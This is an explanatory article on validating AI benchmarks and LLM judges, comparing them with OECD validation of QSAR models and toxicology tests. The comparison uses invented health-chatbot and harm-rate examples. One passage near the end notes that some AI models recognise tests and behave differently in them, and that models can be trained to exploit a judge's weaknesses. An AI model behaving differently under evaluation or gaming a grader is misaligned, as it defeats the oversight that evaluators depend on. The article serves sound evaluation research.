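# Validating AI benchmarks and output classifiers: what they measure and where they can be trusted

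## Benchmarks, output classifiers and the claims made from their scores

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring a model's answers to them. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a page of advice is harder because a person or program has to read it. When a large language model (LLM, a program trained to produce text) writes the page, another program now often scores it. A classifier is any automated procedure that assigns a label or grade to an AI output. An LLM judge is a classifier made by giving an LLM an output and written grading instructions; it returns a verdict such as "correct", "harmful" or "7 out of 10".

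Validation tests whether benchmarks and output classifiers measure what their makers say they measure. The property being measured, such as reasoning ability or harmfulness, is the concept (psychologists say "construct"). Nobody can observe a concept directly, so people infer it from scores. NIST, the US standards institute, said in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that automated benchmarks are common and especially useful when time, expertise or money is short, but that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

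### From 500 answers to one sentence

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that answers health questions. Its engineers ask the model 500 questions, once each. An LLM judge reads the answers and labels 470 "safe" and 30 "unsafe", a score of 94%. The company then announces on its website that the model is "safe for medical advice". Everything here except the website's claim is ordinary practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of the medical literature, lists safety among the criteria that researchers use LLM judges to assess.

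The claim can fail because of choices made before the model answers anything. One is the choice of the 500 questions. If most of them came from a licensing exam, they include few from parents who forget to mention their child's weight, and the score is no evidence of how well the model answers those parents. Another is the definition of "unsafe". It surely covers a wrong dose, but two sensible teams could disagree about whether it covers a correct answer that omits the advice to go to hospital, and so get different scores from the same 500 answers.

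The model then answers the questions, and its answers depend on the conditions of the test. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so a second run produces different answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine governments and the European Union, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. It also asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on. The engineers also sent each question as a single message, whereas patients ask follow-up questions.

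Next, the judge makes mistakes. How many, and of which kind, takes some arithmetic, which comes below.

The division at the end gives a clumsy omission and a lethal dose the same weight, as one unsafe answer each. The resulting score also doesn't reflect that the 500 questions are a sample. Even if the engineers had drawn them at random from a large pool of similar questions, chance alone would leave a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 96%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also from early 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions like them. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which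 only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

"This judge gave the label 'safe' to 94% of the model's single replies to these questions" is a true report. "Safe for medical advice" is a broader claim that covers questions other people will ask next year and assumes that 6% is an acceptable rate of unsafe answers. The percentage alone doesn't support that claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies psychologists' theory of testing to machine learning, therefore treats validity as a property of the inference that someone draws from a score. The more theoretical the inference, the more conditions have to hold. On this view, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without specifying the concept and the use. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that concept for that use. There may be plenty of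 evidence for using the company's 94% for one purpose, such as picking the better of two prototypes, and almost none for using it for another.

Real benchmarks have longer chains than this. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour in 12 hazard categories, one of which includes health advice. A group of classifiers labels each response as violating the benchmark's policy or not. The chatbot's percentage of violations is then divided by that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, at 0.1% of responses. So if the reference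 violates the policy in 4% of its responses and a new chatbot does so in 5%, the chatbot is graded "Good", meaning it behaves about as well as a small open model.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers were the largest source of error they observed, and that the error band around a result can span several grades. They write that no evaluation can guarantee safety. They also list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark does not cover, so a chatbot could earn "Excellent" and still get doses wrong. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) catalogues ways in which benchmarks go wrong. It grew out of a list of risks that the developers of an earlier version of the benchmark thought could give people a false sense of safety.

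### Ways of scoring, and why models came to grade models

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which checks whether the model's answer is identical to the correct one, such as "B". For code, the evaluator can run the program the model wrote and test whether it produces the right results. Both rules take little effort to apply and require no opinion about quality. They work on closed questions with short, specific answers, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* are the kind most older benchmarks contained.

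Matching words is an unreliable way to score free text, because two answers can give the same advice with no word in common, as "Give 5 ml" and "one teaspoonful" do. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the overlap between an answer and a reference text, which Zheng and colleagues considered ineffective for open-ended questions. To recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing, a program needs roughly the command of language that the benchmark is supposed to test, and the programs that have it are language models.

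A classifier can be trained on examples that people have labelled. For AILuminate, three human raters labelled each sampled response, and MLCommons trained existing models further on the majority labels. MLCommons keeps the classifiers' details secret because a developer who had the classifiers could use them to filter a system's responses and get a perfect score, even if the system wasn't perfectly safe.

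An LLM judge needs no such training set, only instructions. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three formats. The judge can pick the better of two answers, grade a single answer, or grade an answer with the help of a reference solution. For long answers, the instructions usually take the form of a rubric, a list of explicit criteria or levels, ideally written by experts in the field. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, the judge goes through such a list criterion by criterion. The score is the points an answer earns minus its penalties, divided by the maximum and multiplied by 100. An answer that earns 10 of 12 possible points and loses 1 for a dangerous statement would score 75, the same as a harmless answer that earned 9. The people who set the weights therefore decide how far completeness can make up for a dangerous statement.

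LLM judges spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and because an early test went well. Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then the strongest model available, with about 3,000 expert votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But on ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, misled by the answer it was grading, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3 in 20. Judges have improved a great deal since, but these failures show that being able to do a task is different from being able to mark it.

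*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used an LLM judge before 2023. By 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, or roughly one in three of those that used an LLM judge, checked the judge against human evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trend at one leading conference, where the share of papers on long-form generation that included human evaluation fell from about 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025.

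The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that automation brings scale and consistency, but asks evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also worries that once a team decides to automate grading, it will drift towards measuring whatever a machine can grade.

### Giving the same wrong verdict every time

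Consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Suppose physicians consider 20 of 100 answers unsafe. Judge A labels all 100 "safe", and does so again on a second and a third run. Its agreement with itself is 100%, and it has found none of the 20. Judge B wavers: it finds 16 on one run, 18 on the next, and they are not all the same ones. B is the less reliable of the two and the only one worth having. (Reliability does matter. A judge that labelled answers by coin toss could not track anything, which is why Ulurmak and Kurban call it necessary but insufficient.)

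In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, behaved much like judge A. It scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and all three scores were identical in 97.3% of cases. Its scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the average score of nine human raters, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation, and were 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the humans cannot explain this, since their scores correlated at 0.967 with one another. Both the judge and the even smaller model that wrote the answers are weak by current standards, so we can't infer from these results how good today's judges are.

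Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026. Qwen 3 8B, another small model, had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, but also the worst position bias. The researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first-placed answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, was off by less than half a point. This bias is therefore avoidable, but rerunning the judge in the same order would not have revealed it. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that agreement among LLM judges is also insufficient as validation, since models can share a bias, such as favoring fluent prose over accurate prose.

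### Four kinds of verdict

Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires reference labels, usually verdicts from human experts on the same outputs. Suppose physicians read all 500 answers from the invented case and find 40 unsafe. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives a confusion table. "Positive" means that the classifier flags an output as what it is meant to detect, here an unsafe answer.

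| | Physicians: unsafe (40) | Physicians: safe (460) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe (30) | 24 true positives | 6 false positives |
| Judge: safe (470) | 16 false negatives | 454 true negatives |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags (24 of 40, or 60%). Specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe (454 of 460, or 98.7%). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly unsafe (24 of 30, or 80%).

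The judge agrees with the physicians on 478 of the 500 answers (95.6%), even though it missed 16 of the 40 dangerous ones. The company's headline figure is also close to the physicians' result. It advertised that 94% of the answers were safe, compared with 92% by the physicians' labels, because the judge's false alarms partly cancel its misses.

Overall agreement makes a classifier look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five candidate judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a given criterion. Physicians marked 77% of cases "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. The paper therefore reports agreement separately for the cases physicians marked "met" (sensitivity) and "not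 met" (specificity).

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the model under test as well as on the judge. If the same judge scored 500 answers from a safer model, only 10 of them unsafe, it would correctly flag 6 and wrongly flag about 6 safe answers at the same sensitivity and specificity. Its precision would drop from 80% to about 50%.

Which error matters more depends on the use. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool, where a firm wants high recall if it fears missing strong candidates and high precision if it fears wasting interviews. MLCommons chose to minimise how often its classifiers pass a violating response as safe, and accepted a high rate of false alarms as a result.

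### One output or a whole model

If the company replaced its judge with the panel of physicians, and the panel never erred, the score would fall to 92%, but every doubt about the exam questions, the missing follow-ups and the meaning of the remaining 8% would remain. If the company instead kept the old judge and had a perfect set of questions, the judge would still label 16 of the 40 unsafe answers as safe.

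An output classifier predicts how an expert would label one output. A benchmark is a procedure for testing a whole model in order to make a claim about it. To check a classifier, an evaluator collects outputs, asks experts to label them and counts the disagreements. The result holds for outputs like the ones in the sample. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), for example, an LLM judge matched trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric decisions about simulated clinical sessions. All the answers came from a single model, GLM-5, so the paper limits its conclusion to the outputs it sampled. Another model might make kinds of errors that were not in the sample.

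Such labels, however many there are, cannot show that the sessions resemble a clinic or that a model with a higher score would serve physicians better. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct a percentage for them, but the correction does not show whether results on exam questions carry over to patients. Testing these claims requires comparing several models' scores with their results on other tests of the same ability and with their behavior once people rely on them. That evidence is slower to gather, and there is much less of it.

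## How chemistry validates predictive models and test methods

Toxicologists also rely on quick substitutes for slow evidence. Giving a chemical to people would be the most direct way to learn whether it harms them, but doing so is rarely ethical. Toxicologists have therefore tested chemicals on animals, bacteria and cells in dishes, and they increasingly use computer programs to predict the results of such tests. Since the 1990s, regulators have been writing rules for deciding which of these substitutes to accept.

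### What a QSAR model does

A QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) model predicts a property of a chemical from its structure. To build a statistical one, modellers take chemicals that laboratories have already tested, describe each molecule with numbers called descriptors, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in oil compared with water, and fit a model that links the descriptors to the test results. Other QSAR models consist of rules, such as a list of molecular fragments known to react with DNA. Both kinds let a user get a prediction for an untested chemical without running an experiment.

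Toxicity models are often built to predict the results of the Ames test, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts the mutant colonies. Between 2020 and 2022, Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences gave modellers the Ames results for 12,134 chemicals and asked them to predict the withheld results for another 1,589. *The predictivity of QSARs for toxicity* (Cronin, Basiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 developers from eleven countries submitted predictions from more than 50 models. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 49.6% to 78.5%; random guessing would score 50%. On average, the models identified about half of the mutagenic chemicals.

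A deep-learning model from Cronin's own group scored lowest. It flagged about one in five of the mutagenic chemicals and about the same share of the others. Its predictions still matched the laboratory results 70.5% of the time, because most of the chemicals were not mutagenic.

Regulators still had good reasons to want such predictions. According to *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recognised that QSAR models could save animals' lives, make testing cheaper and strengthen chemical regulation. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, requires manufacturers to supply detailed information about their products. *Computational Strategies for Assessing Adverse Outcome Pathways* lists QSAR among the tools accepted under that law. A manufacturer can therefore submit a favourable prediction instead of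 paying for an experiment, and the regulator needs a way to tell a good model from one that flags chemicals at random.

### The five principles of 2004

A workshop in Setubal, Portugal, proposed a first set of principles in 2002 (Patterson, Whelan and Worth, 2021, *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology*). The OECD's member countries agreed on a revised version in November 2004. The revised principles list five pieces of information that should accompany a model proposed for regulatory use, with an official note on the purpose of each, but they set no pass mark (OECD, 2004). *AlvaQSAR*, a 2026 paper on a prediction website, confirms that they are still the core expectations for such models.

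A model needs "a defined endpoint", an exactly specified result to predict. Laboratories can measure the same kind of toxicity with different protocols and get different numbers, so the developer has to identify the experiment whose result the model predicts. Patterson and colleagues explain that this had to be spelled out because data were scarce and modellers tended to pool results from different protocols, while regulators expected results from one standard protocol. The OECD admits in its note that regulators' own categories can be loose. A "no-observed-effect level" counts as a defined endpoint in the sense that a regulation requires it, but it does not refer to a specific effect in a specific organ under specified conditions.

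The algorithm should be unambiguous, so that others can reproduce the predictions. Companies that sell QSAR software do not always reveal how it works. The OECD did not rule out models with undisclosed algorithms, but warned that nobody can independently establish their performance, which is likely to make regulators less willing to accept them.

Developers should also state the applicability domain, the range of inputs and conditions within which the model's results have a known reliability. The OECD describes QSARs as "reductionist models", which inevitably work only for some structures, properties and mechanisms. Modellers can define the domain in several ways, and a narrower domain usually improves accuracy within it but excludes more chemicals. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which chemicals it covers.

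The fourth principle, on performance, calls for measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity. Goodness-of-fit is how closely the model reproduces the results it was built from. Robustness is how well it holds up when its developers leave out some of those results and refit it. Predictivity is how well it does on chemicals not used to develop it, which is what matters to a regulator assessing a new chemical. The three can differ widely. Software can calculate thousands of descriptors for each molecule, and Cronin and colleagues warn that a model with enough of them can match its training data almost perfectly by fitting coincidences, then fail on unfamiliar chemicals.

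Under the fifth principle, a model should have "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible", meaning an account of why its descriptors should be connected with the endpoint. Many mutagens, for instance, are molecules that readily accept electrons and bond with DNA, so a descriptor of how readily a molecule accepts electrons has a plausible link to the Ames result. Cronin's unsuccessful model had no such descriptor, because calculating it for 12,000 molecules would have taken too much computing. The OECD wanted developers to consider whether a mechanism might exist and to document the answer. It did not intend to reject models that lacked a mechanistic interpretation.

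### When a valid model gives an unacceptable prediction

All five principles concern the model, but regulators often have to decide about one chemical. Experience taught them that a model can satisfy every principle and still produce a prediction that they should not use. In the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a group of more than 40 experts therefore added four principles for individual predictions:

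1. The input to the model should be correct.
2. The substance should be within the model's applicability domain.
3. The prediction should be reliable.
4. The outcome should be fit for the regulatory purpose, that is, good enough for the decision at hand.

An input can be wrong because the user identified a substance by a registry number that could refer to more than one structure, or entered only the main ingredient of a mixture.

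Reliability takes the most work to assess, because a model that is accurate overall can be poor for a particular family of chemicals. Gissi (2023), in *Assessment of (Q)SAR predictions and results*, gives an example from the European Chemicals Agency, which co-led the project, in which the substance is an amine with a chain of eight carbon atoms. If the model predicts similar amines with six to ten carbons well, the uncertainty on this point is low. If the only similar amines with data have three to six carbons, the uncertainty is medium, even if the model predicts them well. If the model gets one of the more similar amines wrong, the uncertainty is high.

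Predictions of "no effect" need special care because a model that works from a list of dangerous fragments will miss any that aren't on the list. The OECD also asks for an explanation when a prediction conflicts with known chemistry, such as when a model predicts that a substance won't cause skin allergies even though it binds to proteins, a known cause.

Assessors record all this in three checklists. The Model Checklist covers the five principles of 2004, and an authority can reuse a completed one as long as the regulatory purpose stays the same. The Prediction Checklist covers a single prediction, and the Result Checklist covers a conclusion drawn from several. For each element of a prediction, the assessor notes whether the submission fulfils it, how much weight it carries and whether the uncertainty is low, medium or high. Missing documentation counts as high uncertainty unless someone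 can justify the gap. High uncertainty on one heavily weighted element makes the whole prediction highly uncertain, even if the other elements rate well. The OECD suggests accepting predictions with low or medium uncertainty, but lets each authority set its own weights and requirements.

How strict a checklist is depends on who fills it in. *Toward In Silico NAMs Analysis of Thyroid Disruption Leading to Developmental Neurotoxicity* (2026) applies the OECD's criteria to models of thyroid disruption. It counts the element "quality of the underlying experimental data" as fulfilled if the modellers reported the experimental conditions or protocols. This checks only that the data are documented, so bad data can pass.

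Agreement between models is stronger evidence if the models are independent, meaning that their developers used different training data, techniques or descriptors. Even then, the OECD treats agreement as reducing uncertainty only if the models have different weaknesses. Suppose two models both predict that a chlorinated compound is harmless. Their agreement adds little if both were trained on few chlorinated compounds, but if one was trained on many, it makes up for the other's weakness. Disagreement leaves the uncertainty unchanged or raises it, and assessors should normally accept a result from disagreeing models only if the better-supported predictions outweigh the others.

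The rule for combining predictions also needs a justification, whether it is a majority vote, an average or the worst case. A trace impurity hardly changes a substance's solubility, so its predicted solubility can carry little weight, but a trace of a mutagenic impurity can make the whole substance mutagenic. An international guideline on impurities in medicines requires two kinds of model, one rule-based and one statistical. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, from 2024, adds a form for reporting combined results.

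The experts did not settle how to measure external predictivity, a model's performance on new chemicals. The 2004 principles require such a measure, but the OECD acknowledged in 2023 that there was no scientific consensus on how to do it. Some of the experts wanted guidance, and Gissi lists a technical annex on the subject as future work. The choice of method matters because a developer who tests a model on close relatives of its training chemicals will get a result that overstates its performance on less similar ones. The framework also sets no general pass marks, partly because scientists have not agreed on any and partly because an acceptable error rate depends on the use.

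### Relevance, reliability and trials in several laboratories

Laboratory tests have separate validation rules, which grew out of a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden. The main text is the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34. The OECD is revising it and expects to finish in 2027, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session in the programme of a 2026 toxicology congress.

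The OECD defines validating a test as establishing its reliability and relevance for a specific purpose. A test is reliable to the extent that laboratories following the same protocol get the same results over time, and relevant to the extent that it correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest. A test needs both because laboratories, like LLM judges, can be consistently wrong.

The process starts with a written statement of what the test measures, who needs it and how to interpret the results. Then, in a preliminary round called prevalidation, at least one laboratory besides the developers' own tries out the protocol. The OECD recommends this round because a test that works well for its developers may work less well in a wider study, where unnoticed limitations emerge.

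The formal trial comes next, and three or four laboratories are often enough for it. The organisers choose chemicals whose known effects range from strong to none, and send them out under code so laboratory staff don't know which results to expect. They decide in advance how much variation and agreement would be acceptable. Independent reviewers then examine the data, and regulators decide for themselves whether to accept the test.

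Finding chemicals with known effects is hard. Data from people would be the most relevant, but they come largely from accidents, workplaces and poisonings, and they include little about chemicals that did people no harm. Without that information, nobody can calculate a test's false positive rate. Animal results are then the default reference, so a test meant to protect people may be approved because its results match those of experiments on rats.

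### Matching the principles to AI

The OECD developed these rules for chemicals, though it notes that the principles for biological tests "may be applicable to other Test Methods". Patterson and colleagues propose factors, adapted from engineering simulations, for judging the credibility of any predictive method in toxicology. Neither extends the rules to AI benchmarks or LLM judges, so the comparison below relies on the OECD for chemicals and argues by analogy for AI.

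An output classifier predicts how a panel of experts would judge a text, much as a QSAR model predicts a laboratory result from a description of a molecule. Both are faster and cheaper than the procedure whose result they predict. A benchmark resembles a laboratory test. It applies a protocol to an AI model, as the test does to a chemical, and the resulting measurement is used as a proxy for effects in the outside world.

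| Requirement for QSAR models and predictions | Counterpart for an output classifier |
|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | A written definition of the label, with a record of who assigned the reference labels and on what instructions |
| Unambiguous algorithm | The judge's exact version and settings, the full grading instructions and the rule that turns its reply into a label |
| Applicability domain | The kinds of outputs, and the models producing them, for which someone has measured the judge's errors |
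| Fit, robustness and predictivity | Agreement with experts, reported separately for the outputs used to write the instructions and for new ones |
| Mechanistic interpretation | Reasons to think that the judge responds to harmful content and not just to alarming words |
| Correct input | The judge received the whole conversation, with nothing cut off |
| Reliable prediction | The judge does well on outputs similar to the one in question |
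| Combination of predictions | Judges that agree and are unlikely to share the same weaknesses |

The separate check on individual predictions may be the most useful practice to borrow. Suppose the company with the health chatbot documents its judge perfectly, but one answer is too long for the judge and the software cuts off the end, which contains a lethal dose. The judge labels the answer "safe". A review of the judge as a whole would find nothing wrong, but a check of this verdict would expose the problem, because the first question is whether the input was correct.

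Nobody can fill in a checklist for each of 50,000 outputs. For the same reason, the OECD lets assessors use the Model Checklist alone when they screen large databases of chemicals. An AI evaluator could do a little better by having software pick out texts that are truncated or in unfamiliar languages and send them to a person.

The rule on combining predictions applies to panels of LLM judges, which can share a bias. If three judges were trained on much the same text, their unanimous verdict may be little more reliable than one judge's. Pairing a judge with a program that checks doses against a table would be closer to what the guideline on medicines requires.

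The comparison with QSAR models fails on one point, reproducibility. Patterson and colleagues observe that the QSAR community did not explicitly consider the need to assess it, because they assumed that software gives the same answer every time. An LLM judge may not, so its evaluators have to run it repeatedly, as laboratories do with their test methods.

For a benchmark, the counterpart of a laboratory protocol is the full set of items, prompts, model settings and scoring rules, and the counterpart of a reference chemical is a model that experts have already studied extensively. In a trial across several laboratories, four organisations might receive access to the same six models, some known to be unsafe, under code names and run the benchmark from the written instructions alone. If their scores for the same model differ by more than chance, the instructions are missing something important.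 If the scores agree but the unsafe models score highest, the benchmark is reliable but not relevant, because it does not measure safety.

### Where molecules and AI models differ

A chemical does not behave differently because it is being tested, and its manufacturer cannot train it to pass the Ames test. Some AI models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's items, or reward it for a particular judge's approval until it has learned the judge's weaknesses. Chemists code samples to hide the chemical's identity from laboratory staff, but AI evaluators may also have to hide from the model that it is being tested.

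It is hard for AI benchmarks to be as open as chemical test methods. The OECD wants detailed protocols in the public domain, but once a benchmark's items are public, developers can train on them. MLCommons keeps the details of its safety classifiers secret for a similar reason. The OECD's approach to patented tests offers a partial solution. It can publish a generic description of such a test along with performance standards, which set out the essential steps, a list of reference chemicals and the accuracy that any version must reach. A benchmark's owners could likewise publish the method and its measured error rates but show the items only to independent reviewers.

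Laboratory endpoints are also better defined than "harm", though by less than one might expect. In the Japanese data, a chemical counted as positive if it at least doubled the number of mutated colonies. No similar count can determine whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. But Cronin and colleagues point out that laboratories may test different doses and that toxicologists must interpret the results. They guess that the results in this dataset would be reproducible about 70% of the time, give or take 10 points, and suggest that the best models may already be as accurate as the data allow.

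The 70% figure is probably too low if it means simple agreement. About 86% of the training chemicals were negative, so two laboratories assigning results at random in that proportion would agree 75% of the time. Whatever the exact figure, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong when the reference label is wrong. The same happens to an LLM judge scored against experts who made a mistake.

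A precise endpoint also may not be the outcome people care about. A positive Ames test is a strong sign that a chemical can cause cancer, but a negative one is less informative because some carcinogens do not act by damaging DNA. Toxicologists can therefore ask separately whether a model predicts the Ames result and whether the Ames result predicts cancer. AI evaluators can likewise measure how well a judge agrees with experts separately from how well those experts foresee harm.

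Damage to the developing brain is perhaps the chemical harm most like the harms of AI. Patterson and colleagues report that animal data on it are scarce and of doubtful relevance to people, so nobody can really show how well the newer cell-based tests predict it. These tests' credibility depends mainly on what scientists know about mechanisms in the human brain. People who evaluate AI often lack outcome data too, and have much less established theory to rely on.

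The biggest weakness in the analogy with chemistry is the speed of change. A pure chemical's properties stay the same, while developers replace AI models within months. The OECD began work on its guidance for test methods in 1998 and published it in 2005, and an approval process that slow would mostly certify models that people no longer used.

An approval in AI cannot last for years as it can in chemistry, but most of chemistry's requirements do not depend on a slow process. An evaluator can define the label, check doubtful verdicts one by one, discount agreement between similar judges and ask outsiders to repeat the test, whichever version of the model is current.

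Chemistry has some rules for handling changes to models and tests. The OECD tells assessors who have a different version of a QSAR program to investigate any differences in its output. For laboratory tests, it asks for a new independent review after a major change, but allows a quicker "catch-up validation" for close relatives of an approved test, using a fixed list of reference chemicals. An evaluator could similarly keep a fixed set of expert-labelled outputs and rerun each new version of a judge on it within hours. This works when the judge changes, but when the chatbot changes, experts have to label new outputs because the old ones contain none of its new mistakes.

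## Defining the concept to be measured

Experts who label a new chatbot's answers need to be told what to look for. Chemistry's rules require a defined endpoint for the same reason. In AI, the instruction may be a single word, such as "harmful", so the experts have to define it themselves.

### One set of answers, two harm rates

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 100 requests for help with something dangerous, such as making a poison. The chatbot refuses 60 and complies with 40. A chemist reads those 40 answers and finds that 30 are wrong or too vague to follow and 10 give correct, usable help. The evaluator can correctly report a harm rate of 40% if a harmful answer is one that complies with a harmful request, or 10% if it is one that would help somebody do harm.

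The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose chatbot B complies with only 20 of the same requests but gives correct, usable help every time.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 80 |
| Complies, but the answer is wrong or vague | 30 | 0 |
| Complies with correct, usable help | 10 | 20 |
| Harm rate, counting compliance | 40% | 20% |
| Harm rate, counting usable help | 10% | 20% |

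B is twice as safe as A if compliance counts as harm and twice as dangerous if only usable help does.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the definition too. If an LLM judge flags exactly the 40 answers in which chatbot A complied, experts who count compliance will agree with it every time, but experts who count only usable help will find that it caught all 10 harmful answers and also flagged 30 of the 90 others, for a specificity of 67% and a precision of 25%. A reader who doesn't know what instructions the experts had therefore can't learn much from the judge's error rates.

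Counting compliance suits a developer who wants to know whether training the chatbot to refuse has worked, since a useless recipe is as much a failure to refuse as a good one. It is also the more cautious choice for anyone planning ahead, because if the next version is better at chemistry and complies just as often, some of the 30 useless answers will become useful.

Counting usable help is better for deciding whether to release this version now, because the danger depends on what an attacker would get from it. It is harder to do, because the expert or LLM judge must know enough chemistry to tell a recipe that works from one that only looks plausible. It also fails when the person asking is the one at risk. If a teenager asks how to fast for two weeks, an incorrect answer may be the most dangerous kind, and a rule that counts only correct help would miss it.

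Neither rate measures how many people would be harmed. To learn how much the chatbot adds to existing dangers, a government would have to count only the answers that give help people could not easily find elsewhere, and there could be fewer than 10 of those.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the social sciences that makes such choices visible. It has four levels:

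- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "harmful".
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things that people can observe.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, such as instructions for human labellers, a classifier or a scoring rule.
- The measurements are the results.

In the example, "complies with a harmful request" and "gives correct, usable help" are alternative systematised concepts. The chemist's instructions are part of the instrument, and the 40% and 10% figures are measurements.

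Wallach and colleagues work through a harder case, text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might limit the groups to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A phrase like "offensive associations" is still too vague, so the evaluator looks to research on language for patterns that a reader can identify, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. An output's score is the number of times these patterns occur in it. The evaluator decides who will count the patterns only after defining them. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

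Separating the definition from the instrument lets people object to the definition without understanding the software. A disabled reader might point out that the list omits the common pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". That omission is a fault in the systematised concept, and better labelling would not fix it. If a bug leaves a listed pattern out of the total, the fault is in the instrument.

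According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both provided only high-level definitions and relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own ideas of a stereotype and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation counts as one.

Mathematical ability can also be defined in different ways. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was designed to measure problem-solving, whereas FrontierMath was designed with AI's possible contributions to mathematical research in mind. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds that a software engineer may only want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. A model could meet the engineer's needs and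 still reach its answers in a way that no human does.

A definition that works for measurement may be a poor basis for action. If a company blocked every output that contained demeaning patterns, it would also block some help for members of the demeaned groups who want to write about their own experiences.

A written definition specifies what the evaluator intends to measure, but the evaluator still needs evidence that the scores measure it. Psychologists have debated what evidence would show this since the 1950s.

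### Meaning from a network of expected relations

Psychologists used to validate many tests by checking them against an outside criterion. An employer who wants to predict job performance can compare applicants' scores with their later work, and needn't care what the test measures. This method does not work for a trait such as anxiety, because nobody has a fully trustworthy criterion for it, and a psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test.

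Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a concept gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that connect it to other things. At least some of those laws must concern things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them.

In their invented example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation alone might only mean that high scorers are ambitious. But the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition explanation now looks unlikely, and the evidence is persuasive because the theory of anxiety predicts this whole pattern,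 including the near-absence of the last two correlations.

Before testing, developers of a "reasoning" benchmark would have to write down how they expect a model that reasons to perform. They might predict that it does worse as problems need more steps, better when it can write out its working, and equally well when a problem is reworded without changing its meaning. They would also have to predict which other abilities should be only weakly related to the scores.

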